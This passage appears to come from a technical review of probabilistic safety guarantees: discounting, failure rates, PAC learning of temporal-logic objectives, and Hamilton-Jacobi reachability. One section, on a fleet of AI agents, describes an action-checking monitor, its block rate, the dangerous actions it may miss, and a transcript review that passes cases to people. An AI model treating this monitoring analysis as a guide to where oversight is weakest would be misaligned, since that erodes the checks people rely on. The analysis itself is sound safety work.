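Each new verification is also another chance to approve an unsafe system. If an operator changes the system 20 times and uses a new 95% confidence test each time, the chance of at least one wrong bound can be as high as 64%. As with the earlier bounds on 100 state-action pairs, 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once takes more data, about twice as much for each version. Data from an old version count towards the new one only if the relevant transition probabilities haven't changed.

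Dalrymple and colleagues are wary of this last assumption even when the AI system stays the same. They argue that its inputs will probably shift over a long deployment, partly because powerful AI creates new situations, and that this makes it difficult to get long-horizon guarantees from testing alone. The same shift can make a world model out of date. Re-verification handles this better than a single certificate, provided the checks are frequent enough to keep up with the changes and someone measures what has changed.

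It also requires someone with the authority to refuse redeployment, because an expiry date on a certificate has little effect if operators can ignore it. In a revised plan for its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA, the UK research funding agency where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper came out, judged that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely. It shifted its focus to improving society's resilience and moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools.

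### Failure rates per hour

Other industries deal with long deployments by limiting the failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309, requires the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition to be of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit comes from historical experience of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these accidents due to system failures, which gives a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The guidance divides this target equally among about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, an admittedly arbitrary estimate of how many an aircraft has.

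The average is the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition at the limit is expected to occur 0.06 times across the fleet, and 100 such conditions are expected to occur six times in total.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, measures the reliability of safety functions that operate continuously or more than once a year in dangerous failures per hour. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has a range of permitted rates. The table gives the upper end of each range, the resulting chance of a dangerous failure in a year of continuous operation, and the failure-free operation needed to establish the rate with 95% confidence by testing alone.

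| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Chance in one year | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.084 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0087 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00088 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000088 | 34,000 years |

These rates apply to a single safety function, such as an emergency brake, and a dangerous failure doesn't always lead to an accident. For functions needed at most once a year, the standard instead limits the average probability that the function fails when called on.

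An hourly failure rate of λ implies a failure probability of 1−e^(−λt) over t hours only if the rate is constant. Policy A has a constant rate, so an engineer can estimate it from any part of its life. Policy B does not fail in its first 1,000 steps, and its average rate up to failure is about 0.001 per step, but neither figure predicts when it will fail. Real components can behave a little like B when they wear out, so a constant rate usually describes only a limited service life.

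The unit of exposure also has to match the risk. The earlier drone had a 2% chance of crashing on landing after 1,000 steps, which averages 0.00002 per step. Multiplying that average by 10,000 steps would give a 20% chance of crashing on a longer flight, although the drone would still land only once. For a risk like this, the probability per flight is more useful.

A third assumption concerns how long a fault can remain hidden. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how engineers calculate that two redundant components, each failing independently with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². For example, two sensors that each fail on one flight in 1,000 would both fail on one flight in a million. This holds if someone checks and repairs them before every flight. If checks happen only every 100 flights, a failed sensor can go unnoticed, and each sensor has a 9.5% chance of having failed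 by the time of the check. The chance that both have failed is 0.9% per 100 flights, or about 90 double failures per million flights. The safety claim therefore depends on the inspection interval as well as the component failure rates.

Testing alone leaves a similar gap. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. By the 3/n bound, 95% confidence in that rate requires three million miles without intervention. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers may become more aggressive around these cars after getting used to them, which would change the rate.

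The largest obstacle for AI systems is that these industries apply their numbers mainly to random hardware faults. To address mistakes in software design, AMC 25.1309 and IEC 61508 require a more rigorous development process for functions whose failure would be more serious, and do not expect engineers to demonstrate a failure rate. A missed transition in a learned controller is closer to a software mistake than to a worn bearing, because every copy of the controller has it and it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

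Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want AI systems that are as safety-critical as aircraft or medical devices to meet standards at least as strict. They note that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels resemble the safety integrity levels in standards such as IEC 61508. But the AI Safety Levels, as they describe them, classify systems by dangerous capabilities and include no failure rate. They prefer requirements that limit how many harmful events of each size may happen per year, which would at least make the period of exposure explicit.

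### A fleet of agents

When many copies of a system run at once, a guarantee for one run has to cover all of them. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the figure is for the company's most-used internal platform.

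Suppose every run lasts one hour and a verifier has shown that the chance of serious failure is at most one in a million per run. If 30,000 agents run around the clock for 31 days, they complete about 22 million runs, and the expected number of serious failures is at most about 22. To limit the chance of even one serious failure that month to 1%, the per-run bound would have to be about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly half of aviation's hourly limit for a single catastrophic condition. Most mistakes by a coding agent are far less harmful than a plane crash, so such a strict limit would make sense only for a narrow definition of serious failure.

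The assumed run length matters only because the bound is per run. Ten-hour runs with the same one-in-a-million bound would mean 2.2 million runs and at most 2.2 expected failures, but each certificate would have to cover ten times as many steps. Stating the bound per agent-hour removes this dependence on run length.

Model error depends on the total number of steps across the fleet. Soni reports more than a billion agent decisions for August. If each counts as one step, ε must be at most 10⁻¹¹ to keep the total error below 0.01. If data were the only way to rule out a missed transition, and one could occur at any decision, establishing this bound on ε with 95% confidence would take 300 billion decisions without a missed transition. At August's rate, the whole fleet would take 25 years to make that many decisions.

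Monitoring could reduce the number of failures without this much data. Mint describes a system that checks every action before the agent carries it out. That check blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. A later review flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to people. The number of blocks can't be converted into a failure rate, because it may include false alarms and leaves out dangerous actions the monitor missed. If every block had stopped a dangerous action and the monitor had missed one such action for every 10,000 it blocked, about two would have got through.

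Whether the agents fail independently affects the pattern of failures but not the expected number. With 22 million runs at one in a million each, independent failures would be scattered through the month, and at least one would be almost certain. If all the agents shared a single flaw that a rare event could trigger, the same per-run probability could instead mean a one-in-a-million chance that every run fails. An operator can investigate the first scattered failure and stop the other agents, but it may be too late to stop any of them if all 30,000 fail within the same few seconds.

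## Does a longer horizon or a discount factor near 1 recover the unbounded probability?

If the model is exact, a longer horizon or a discount factor near 1 does recover the unbounded probability, because R_T and R_γ both approach R∞ as T grows and γ goes to 1. If the model may be slightly wrong, the verifier also has to know something about the true system, such as how soon its failures happen or how small its transition probabilities can be.

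For a known chain, the truncation error R∞ − R_T goes to zero because every run that fails does so at some finite step. Under discounting, a run that fails at step τ loses a weight of 1−γ^τ, which is at most (1−γ)τ. Therefore

R∞ − R_γ ≤ (1−γ)m,

where m is the average failure time, counting runs that never fail as zero. In a finite chain m is always finite, so the gap closes as γ goes to 1.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the chain. In the one-state system, where R∞ is 1, p = 0.001 gives m = 1,000, and γ = 0.99999 gives R_γ = 0.990. If p is one in a million, m is a million and the same γ gives R_γ = 0.091.

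### The order of the limits

Suppose the one-state model has p = 0 but the true p is ε. The model's R_γ is then 0 at every γ. The table gives the true R_γ.

| ε | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00099 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000099 | 0.0010 | 0.091 |

The true value goes to 0 as ε shrinks with γ fixed, and to 1 as γ approaches 1 with ε fixed. If ε goes to 0 and γ goes to 1 while ε/(1−γ) stays equal to a constant c, the limit is c/(1+c), which can take any value between 0 and 1. The fixed-horizon probability behaves the same way, with a limit of 1−e^(−c) if the horizon T grows as ε shrinks so that Tε stays equal to c.

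Verifiers often raise T or γ until the computed result stops changing. This shows that the result is close to the model's R∞, but not that the model's R∞ is close to the true one. In this example, the computed result stays at 0 as T or γ increases.

### Choosing a horizon

A longer horizon leaves out fewer late failures but gives the model error more steps to grow. Suppose that in the true system, the probability of a failure after step T is at most Cρ^T, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. The model's R_T differs from the true R_T by at most Tε, and the true R_T differs from R∞ by at most Cρ^T. The total error is therefore at most

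Tε + Cρ^T.

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best horizon,

T = ln(C·ln(1/ρ)/ε) / ln(1/ρ).

For ρ = 0.99, C = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this horizon is about 690 steps, and the total error is at most about 0.008.

| T | Model error, Tε | Late failures, 0.99^T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| 690 | 0.0069 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
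| 2,000 | 0.020 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.10 |

Halving the best horizon raises the bound to 0.035, but doubling it raises the bound only to 0.014, so choosing T too long is safer than choosing it too short. If more data cuts ε to one in a million, the best horizon grows to about 920 steps and the bound falls to 0.001. A verifier who knows C and ρ can therefore approach R∞ by collecting data and lengthening the horizon in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε.

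The same calculation for discounting gives a total error of at most ε/(1−γ) + (1−γ)m. With the same C and ρ, m is at most C/(1−ρ) = 100. The best γ is then about 0.9997, and the error bound is 2√(εm) = 0.063, eight times as large as for the fixed horizon. The bound is larger because discounting also reduces the weight of early failures, whereas R_T counts them in full.

C and ρ describe the true system, and the verifier cannot infer them from the model's late failures. The one-state model with p = 0 never fails, so inferring C from it would give C = 0. If the true p is 0.00001, the probability of failing after step 690 is 0.993, not the 0.001 in the table. The assumption is much easier to defend for the system that shuts down safely with probability 0.01 at each step. If the engineer knows that this shutdown works, the probability of still running after T steps is at most 0.99^T, whatever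 the probability of failure.

### What no learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that even a cleverer learning method could not do without such knowledge. Their learner looks for the policy most likely to satisfy a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). It can sample the next state from any state and action it chooses, N times in total, before outputting a policy.

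A formula is PAC-learnable in their sense if a single algorithm can, in every finite environment and with probability at least 1−β, find a policy within η of the best achievable probability. N may grow only polynomially in 1/η, 1/β and the numbers of states and actions. The polynomial may depend on the formula but not on the transition probabilities.

The theorem is that a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "No failure in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "never fail" and "eventually reach the dock" are not.

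The proof uses a pair of environments in which two actions swap roles, like the two worlds described earlier. In each environment, both actions leave the starting state with probability p. When the system leaves, the right action takes it to a good state and the wrong action takes it to a bad state, where it stays forever. The aim is to reach the good state, and always taking the right action does so with probability 1.

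As before, the learner cannot tell the two environments apart until it sees a departure from the starting state. If it sees none, then whatever policy it outputs, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because a departure that ends well in one ends badly in the other. The policy therefore can't be near-optimal in both, and in at least one environment the learner is wrong at least half the time. The probability of seeing no departure is at least (1−p)^N. Keeping the overall chance of a bad policy below β therefore requires

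N ≥ ln(2β) / ln(1−p).

For β = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no finite N is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues cover all other non-finitary formulas by using runs in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For example, a run that stays safe forever satisfies "never fail", but a failure after any number of safe steps would violate it. Every non-finitary formula has a run like this, or one that violates the formula even though, after any number of steps, a different continuation could satisfy it. They label the states of the two environments to match such a run, which reduces the problem of reaching the good state to that of satisfying the formula.

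They also ran several published algorithms on these environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

The same difficulty affects a verifier who only wants to check a fixed policy. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) quotes Daca and colleagues (2017) as saying that "some information about the Markov chain is necessary for providing statistical guarantees".

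The theorem covers the worst case over all environments, including those where p is 10⁻²⁰. Nobody could learn the right action there, but this wouldn't matter for a machine with a ten-year service life. So the result is as much an argument against requiring R∞ as against trying to learn it. The result matters more at p = 10⁻⁶, which is too rare to show up in most test programmes but common enough to cause a failure in service.

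### Discounted temporal logic

The discounted LTL of Alur and colleagues avoids the impossibility result by changing the objective. Their 2023 paper proves that a PAC algorithm exists for every formula in which each temporal operator has a discount factor below 1. The algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. This is possible because distant events hardly affect a discounted formula's value. If every factor is 0.99, events from step 459 onwards change the value by less than 0.01.

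The guarantee applies only to the discounted value. For "never fail", that value is 1−R_γ, so the earlier points about R_γ and late failures still hold. For more complicated formulas, the change in meaning can be harder to notice. One example is "eventually p holds forever", with both discount factors at 0.99. An unbroken stretch of m steps with p true, starting at step n, has value 0.99^n × (1−0.99^m), and a run gets the value of its best stretch. A run in which p is false until step 50 and true forever after satisfies the original formula and gets 0.605, which is less than the 0.634 for a run that violates the formula because p is true for the first 100 steps and false forever after.

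With discounting, the best policy may also need unlimited memory if the operators have different discount factors. Alur and colleagues (2023) leave open whether an algorithm can always find an optimal policy in that case. If all operators share one discount factor, they show that some optimal policy needs only finite memory, and that an algorithm can compute it for a known decision process.

Temporal logic over a fixed horizon is simpler, but it loses some distinctions between properties. Alur and colleagues point out that "p holds infinitely often" and "p eventually holds forever" both mean there that p holds at the last step.

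### Discounting only some of the steps

In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) keep the original formula as the aim but change how the discount works. They translate the formula into an automaton that tracks a run's progress. A run satisfies the formula if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often. The learner receives a reward of 1 at each visit, and the discount applies only at these visits, so the time between them does not reduce the total reward.

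They show with a small example why ordinary discounting fails here, even when γ is close to 1. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a checkpoint. One route passes the checkpoint every second step and never fails. Another passes it at every step, but with probability 0.4 the robot gets stuck at the start. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted number of visits is about 50 for the safe route and 60 for the risky one, so an ordinary learner takes the risky route. Raising γ doesn't help, because the risky route still has more visits on average. With eventual discounting, the safe route's value is 100 and the risky route's is 60, so the learner takes the safe route.

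Let V be the expected reward under eventual discounting. Voloshin and colleagues prove that (1−γ)V differs from the probability of satisfying the formula by at most

ln(1/γ) · O,

where O is the average number of accepting visits in runs that violate the formula. The policy with the highest V is then within 2·ln(1/γ) times the largest O of the best achievable probability.

How much this helps depends on the formula. For "eventually reach the target", runs that never reach it make no accepting visits, so O is 0 and (1−γ)V equals the undiscounted probability. But then (1−γ)V, like that probability, jumps when the model misses a transition. For "never fail", every safe step is an accepting visit, so the discount applies at every step and (1−γ)V is 1−R_γ. In the one-state system, O is 1/p. With p = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.99999, the bound is 10, which is useless for a probability.

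With finitely many states and actions, the largest O over the policies that matter is finite, so a γ close enough to 1 gives a near-optimal policy. But O depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is still not PAC-learnable. They write that when O is infinite, some bad policies look as good as the best ones "until the heat death of the universe". They consider this tolerable for a heuristic, but it is a poor basis for a safety certificate, which has to hold throughout that time.

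### Assuming a smallest transition probability

Other researchers keep the original objective and assume more about the system. The most common assumption is a known lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. Brázdil and colleagues used this assumption in 2014 to obtain a PAC guarantee for unbounded reachability, and described how to extend the method to LTL.

The assumption makes a clean record much more informative. Without it, 3,000 clean observations show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per step is below 0.001, but R∞ may still be 1. If p_min is 0.001, the failure transition either has a probability of at least 0.001 or doesn't exist. The same 3,000 observations then rule it out with 95% confidence, and with 10,000 the chance of missing an existing transition is at most 0.00005. Once the verifier knows which transitions are possible, better estimates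 of their probabilities bring the computed R∞ closer to the true one.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) adopts the assumption and repeats the argument that it is light and realistic in many settings, especially compared with knowing every possible transition. That seems right for a communication protocol whose only randomness is a coin toss in its own code. The assumption is hard to justify for a learned model of a physical system, where small probabilities have no obvious lower limit. If the verifier assumes p_min = 0.001 and the true failure probability is 0.0001, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 observations will include no failure. The verifier would then report R∞ = 0 when the true value is 1.

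Some methods try to work without a known limit. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues discuss, returns a policy and the best bound on its error that it could establish within a time budget. That bound can be 1, which gives no information. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that p_min and similar quantities are usually unknown. Its algorithm refines its estimates of them in stages, with a PAC guarantee at each stage. However, as described earlier, nobody can tell when the learner has reached the optimal policy.

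In a system with continuous states, the verifier needs to know which disturbances are possible. For a closed and bounded safe region, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever exactly when the region contains an invariant set, which is a set that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. Leaving out a rare disturbance can therefore hide the fact that failure is certain, as cutting off the Gaussian noise did in the earlier example.

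### Assuming a bound on the time to the end

The earlier trade-off applies again when there is a bound on how long the system takes to reach a target. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes a limit L on the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. Stopping after 2(L+1)/η steps then lowers the reachability probability by at most η/2, because few of these runs can take much longer than the average. The paper's guarantee is PAC learning for unbounded reachability in two-player turn-based games.

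If the target is the failure set, L = 100 and η = 0.01, this horizon is 20,200 steps. With a model error of ε = 0.00001, the error in R_T could reach 0.2, so the horizon is too long for this model. When only L is known, the best horizon is √(L/ε), or about 3,200 steps, and the total error is at most 2√(Lε) = 0.063, the same as the earlier bound for discounting. A fixed horizon is better than a discount only when the verifier knows that late failures quickly become rare, not just that failures happen early on average.

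*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses a stronger assumption, for games in which players act simultaneously. It assumes that the possible transitions are known and that from every state, with at least some fixed probability, the system reaches the target within as many steps as there are states. For example, suppose that from each of ten states a mission ends within ten steps with probability at least 0.1. The probability that it is still running then falls by at least a tenth every ten steps. This corresponds to ρ = 0.9895 and C = 1.11, close to the values in the worked example.

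Even a slightly wrong model can help the verifier find C and ρ here, because ending within ten steps is a short-horizon event. With ε = 0.00001, the model's probability of that event is wrong by at most 0.0001. The verifier still needs a reliable upper bound on ε and a model that includes every state the system can reach.

In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022) calculate the worst-case probability, over a set of models, of reaching a target without leaving a safe region, with no time limit. They prove that repeating the backward recursion, with the least favourable model at each step, converges to this probability. Earlier methods required every model in the set to give zero probability to the same transitions. Gracia and colleagues drop this requirement, so the set can include transitions that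 nobody has observed.

Suppose the vehicle that docks with probability 0.1 per step could also have an unseen crash with probability up to 0.001 per step. The worst-case probability of crashing before docking is then about 0.01. If the vehicle keeps driving and never docks, the worst-case probability of eventually crashing is 1.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

A designer who only has to choose a policy may not need an accurate value of R∞. Any γ close enough to 1 that the policy with the lowest R_γ also has the lowest R∞ is sufficient. Several learning algorithms for LTL rely on this idea by turning the formula into a discounted reward. The best policy for that reward is also best for the formula once the discount factors are close enough to their limits.

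How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities (Alur et al., 2023). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the difficulty of choosing it can lead to suboptimal policies or inefficient learning in practice. Alur et al. (2021) also showed that converting "always stay safe" to a discounted objective cannot yield a PAC algorithm if the conversion has to work step by step from samples.

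*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor of a known decision process as the smallest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, meaning that it stays optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. If the objective is to minimize R_γ, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the lowest R∞, because R_γ approaches R∞ for every policy as γ approaches 1.

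The threshold exists in every finite decision process. A memoryless policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two such policies either always agree or cross only finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ passes the last crossing.

Before that point the ranking can change repeatedly. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions whose values are 1, 6γ−8γ² and (8/3)γ−(16/9)γ². The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second from 1/4 to 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. The third action ties with the first at exactly γ = 3/4, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, not 1/2. They also construct decision processes in which the better of two policies switches any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. So a policy that is best at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 could still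 be worse than another at a higher discount factor.

A simple safety problem shows how the threshold depends on the model. Suppose a system can stay in its main mode, which fails with probability p per step, or switch to a backup mode. The switch itself fails with probability 0.01, and after that the backup never fails. For any positive p below 0.01, switching has the lower R∞, 0.01 compared with 1. It has the lower R_γ only if

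γ > (1−100p)/(1−p).

| p | Blackwell discount factor | Best choice above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9009 | switch |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9999 | switch |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.9999999 | switch |
| 0 | 0 | stay |

If the model has p = 0 but the true value is one in a million, the model's threshold is 0. However close γ is to 1, a designer will still choose to stay in the main mode, which is certain to fail eventually.

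Grand-Clément and Petrik also give an upper limit on the threshold that does not require comparing all the policies, provided the transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with a known common denominator. For the mode-switching problem with p = 0.001, which has three states and a denominator of 1,000, this limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹² below 1, although the actual threshold is 0.9009. Linear programming can still handle a discount factor that close to 1 in polynomial time, because the running time depends on how many digits the number has. But no realistic amount of data would make ε small compared with 10⁻¹¹².

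*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves this limit and extends it to two-player games. It also shows that some decision processes actually have a threshold extremely close to 1. In one example, an action has an immediate payoff but can also lead, through a series of rare steps, to a permanent payoff of the opposite sign. With five states, four rare steps of probability 0.001 each and an immediate payoff three times the permanent one, the threshold is within about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. A catastrophe that requires several unlikely faults in a row has the same structure.

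Allamigeon and colleagues note that any limit on the threshold requires some assumption of this kind, and that estimating the probabilities as frequencies in historical data naturally gives them a common denominator. But the true probabilities need not share that denominator. A thousand observations produce frequencies in thousandths, but the true failure probability can still be one in a million. A discount factor chosen using the estimated denominator is therefore high enough for the estimated model but may be too low for the real system.

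Grand-Clément and Petrik offer a partial remedy by extending the Blackwell discount factor to sets of possible models. If the designer allows p to be anything from 0 to 0.001, the worst case for staying in the main mode is p = 0.001, and the robust choice is to switch once γ exceeds 0.9009. Switching is the right choice when the true p is one in a million. But if the true p is 0, the designer has accepted a 1% chance of failure when staying in the main mode carried no risk.

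## Can discounting leave the set of safe states unchanged?

Discounting leaves the set of safe states unchanged if it multiplies every future safety margin by a positive number, because this can't change a margin's sign. But distant failures then have values so close to zero that a small error can hide them. Other discounted equations change the set of safe states even when solved exactly.

These equations come from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that measures how close a system comes to failing instead of how likely it is to fail. The safety margin g is a function of the state that is negative exactly where the system has failed. For a robot, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest clearance the designer accepts. The value V of a state is the lowest margin the system will reach from there if the controller keeps this minimum as high as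 possible against the worst disturbances, such as wind. If V is negative, disturbances can force a failure; otherwise the controller can always prevent one, and the state belongs to the safe set.

This depends only on which disturbances the model allows, not on how probable they are, so a gust that the modeller forgot has the same effect as a missed transition.

The classical method computes V on a grid. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses 161 points along each axis for a system with two state variables, or about 26,000 points. With six variables, the same spacing would need 17 trillion. Many researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to learn V from data for larger systems.

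### Why learning methods use a discount

In discrete time, the value satisfies

V(x) = min(g(x), V(x′)),

where x′ is the next state when the controller and the disturbance both make their best moves. The worst margin from now on is either the current one or the worst margin from the next state on.

This equation has more than one solution for V. For a robot parked safely with a margin of 1, it becomes V = min(1, V), and every number up to 1 solves it. The correct value is the largest solution, 1. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any constant below the lowest margin solves the equation for every state.

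On a grid, the verifier can get the right solution by starting value iteration from g. The k-th pass then gives the worst margin over the next k steps. But a learning program starts from an arbitrary neural network and makes errors. If it wrongly gives the parked robot a value of −1, the next update computes min(1, −1) = −1, so the error never disappears.

This problem does not arise when the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate solutions by at least a fixed factor. The equation then has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

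### The discounted safety equation

In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed the equation

V(x) = (1−γ)g(x) + γ min(g(x), V(x′)).

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, including Fisac, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues, as with R_γ. If the episode ends, the current margin is the final score. Taking the minimum with g(x) never increases the difference between two candidate solutions, and the factor γ shrinks it, so the update is a contraction.

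However, the solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is 1 for k steps and then drops to −1. In the failed state, V is −1. One step earlier it is (1−γ) − γ = 1−2γ, two steps earlier it is 1−2γ², and k steps earlier it is

V = 1 − 2γ^k.

At γ = 0.99 this is positive once k reaches 69, so the equation classifies a state as safe even if failure is guaranteed 69 or more steps later. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, 69 steps take about 1.4 seconds. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the limit to 693 steps, or about 14 seconds.

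Discounting can only make a state look safer than it is. The discounted value mixes the current margin with later ones, none of which is below the worst margin, so it is never lower than the undiscounted value. A state with a negative discounted value is therefore unsafe, but one with a positive discounted value may be unsafe too. For this reason, Rao and colleagues equate the safe set with the states of nonnegative discounted value only in the limit as γ goes to 1.

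The result also depends on how the designer scales the margin. If the failed state has a margin of −9 instead of −1, the value k steps earlier is 1 − 10γ^k, and a state that is certain to fail is classified as safe only if the failure is at least 230 steps away. The undiscounted safe set is the same for both margins because it depends only on where g is negative.

Rao and colleagues also give a version for random systems, which uses the expected value at the next state in place of V(x′). If the margin is 1 in every working state and −1 in every failed one, the solution is

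V = 1 − 2R_γ.

So V is positive whenever the discounted failure probability is below one half. The earlier one-state system with p = 0.001 has R_0.99 = 0.090, so V = 0.82, even though the system is certain to fail eventually. Here the discounted safety equation has the same bias as checking R_γ against a tolerance of 50%.

This bias may be acceptable for a short manoeuvre. An emergency swerve is over in seconds, so it does little harm if the value leaves out failures that are minutes away. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use a discounted reachability equation to learn when a car on a slippery road can still avoid an obstacle without losing stability. They call the result a finite-horizon safety set, and they tested the resulting controller on a real vehicle.

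### Shifted margins and reach-avoid problems

Akametalu and colleagues discount in a different way. They choose a number L that the margin never exceeds in size, and subtract it so that no shifted margin is above zero. They then multiply the shifted margin at step t by γ^t, take the lowest result over all steps, and add L back. The value is

Z = L + min over t of γ^t (g(x_t) − L).

With L = 1, the earlier trajectory again has the value 1−2γ^k. With L = 10 and γ = 0.99, its value is 10 − 11γ^k if the failure is at most 19 steps away and 1 if it is further away. A state that is certain to fail therefore passes as safe if the failure is at least 10 steps away, so a designer should keep L as small as the margins allow.

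At a threshold of zero, this method also overstates the safe set. Akametalu and colleagues offer a correction for cases where the lowest margin is known to always occur within T steps. The verifier then treats a state as unsafe if Z is at most L(1−γ^T). With L = 1, T = 100 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.634. The verifier rejects every state that fails within 100 steps, but it also rejects a state whose margin stays at 0.5 forever. If the assumed T is wrong, a state that is certain to fail in 169 steps can still pass.

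They tested the method on a point with controlled acceleration that has to stay inside a box. The two thresholds gave one set larger than the exact safe set and one smaller, and both sets came closer to the exact one with less discounting. Value iteration from an all-zero start agreed with their earlier solution to within 0.0003. No single threshold gives the exact safe set, though, and the correction needs the same kind of knowledge about failure times as recovering R∞.

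Discounting has the opposite effect when the system must reach a target without failing on the way. Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues developed discounted equations for these reach-avoid problems in 2021. Suppose the score is 1 inside the target and −1 before it, and each step has a chance of 1−γ of ending the attempt. A run that safely reaches the target at step k then has the value

2γ^k − 1.

At γ = 0.99 this value is negative if the journey takes 69 steps or more, so discounting wrongly rejects long but successful journeys. A positive value still proves that the system can reach the target safely, just as the discounted docking probability was a cautious estimate of success. If a designer knows a place where the system can stop and stay safe, they can make that place the target, and the bias then makes the safety check more cautious.

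### A discount that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin itself by a positive weight that shrinks over time. In discrete time, the equation is

V(x) = min(g(x), γV(x′)),

and its solution is the lowest value of γ^t g(x_t) over all future steps. The weight γ^t is always positive, so the product is negative exactly when the margin is. V is therefore negative if the system ever fails, however late, and never negative if it does not.

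El-Hajj and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Jason Choi and colleagues with a discounted value that keeps the sign. They add a proof that the recursive equation is a contraction with exactly one solution. Any positive weight would keep the sign, even one that grows over time, but only a shrinking weight makes the equation a contraction. A growing weight would enlarge the differences between candidate solutions at each update.

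Akametalu and colleagues had considered the same formula in 2018 and rejected it. They wanted distant margins to matter less, but multiplying a positive margin by a small weight brings it closer to zero and makes it more likely to be the minimum. This objection is correct about the size of V, which no longer measures how much clearance the system will have, but it doesn't apply to the sign of V.

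The table compares the two forms at γ = 0.99 for the trajectory with margin 1 before failure and −1 afterwards.

| Steps to failure | Discounted safety equation | Sign-preserving form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| 69 | 0.0003 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.37 |
| 500 | 0.99 | −0.0066 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | −0.00004 |
| never | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, if the system never fails, its weighted margin stays positive but shrinks towards zero, so the value over an infinite horizon is exactly 0, however large the clearance. El-Hajj and colleagues define the states that lead to the target set, here the failure set, by V ≤ 0 in one passage and by V < 0 in another. Over an infinite horizon, only the strict inequality works, because every state satisfies V ≤ 0.

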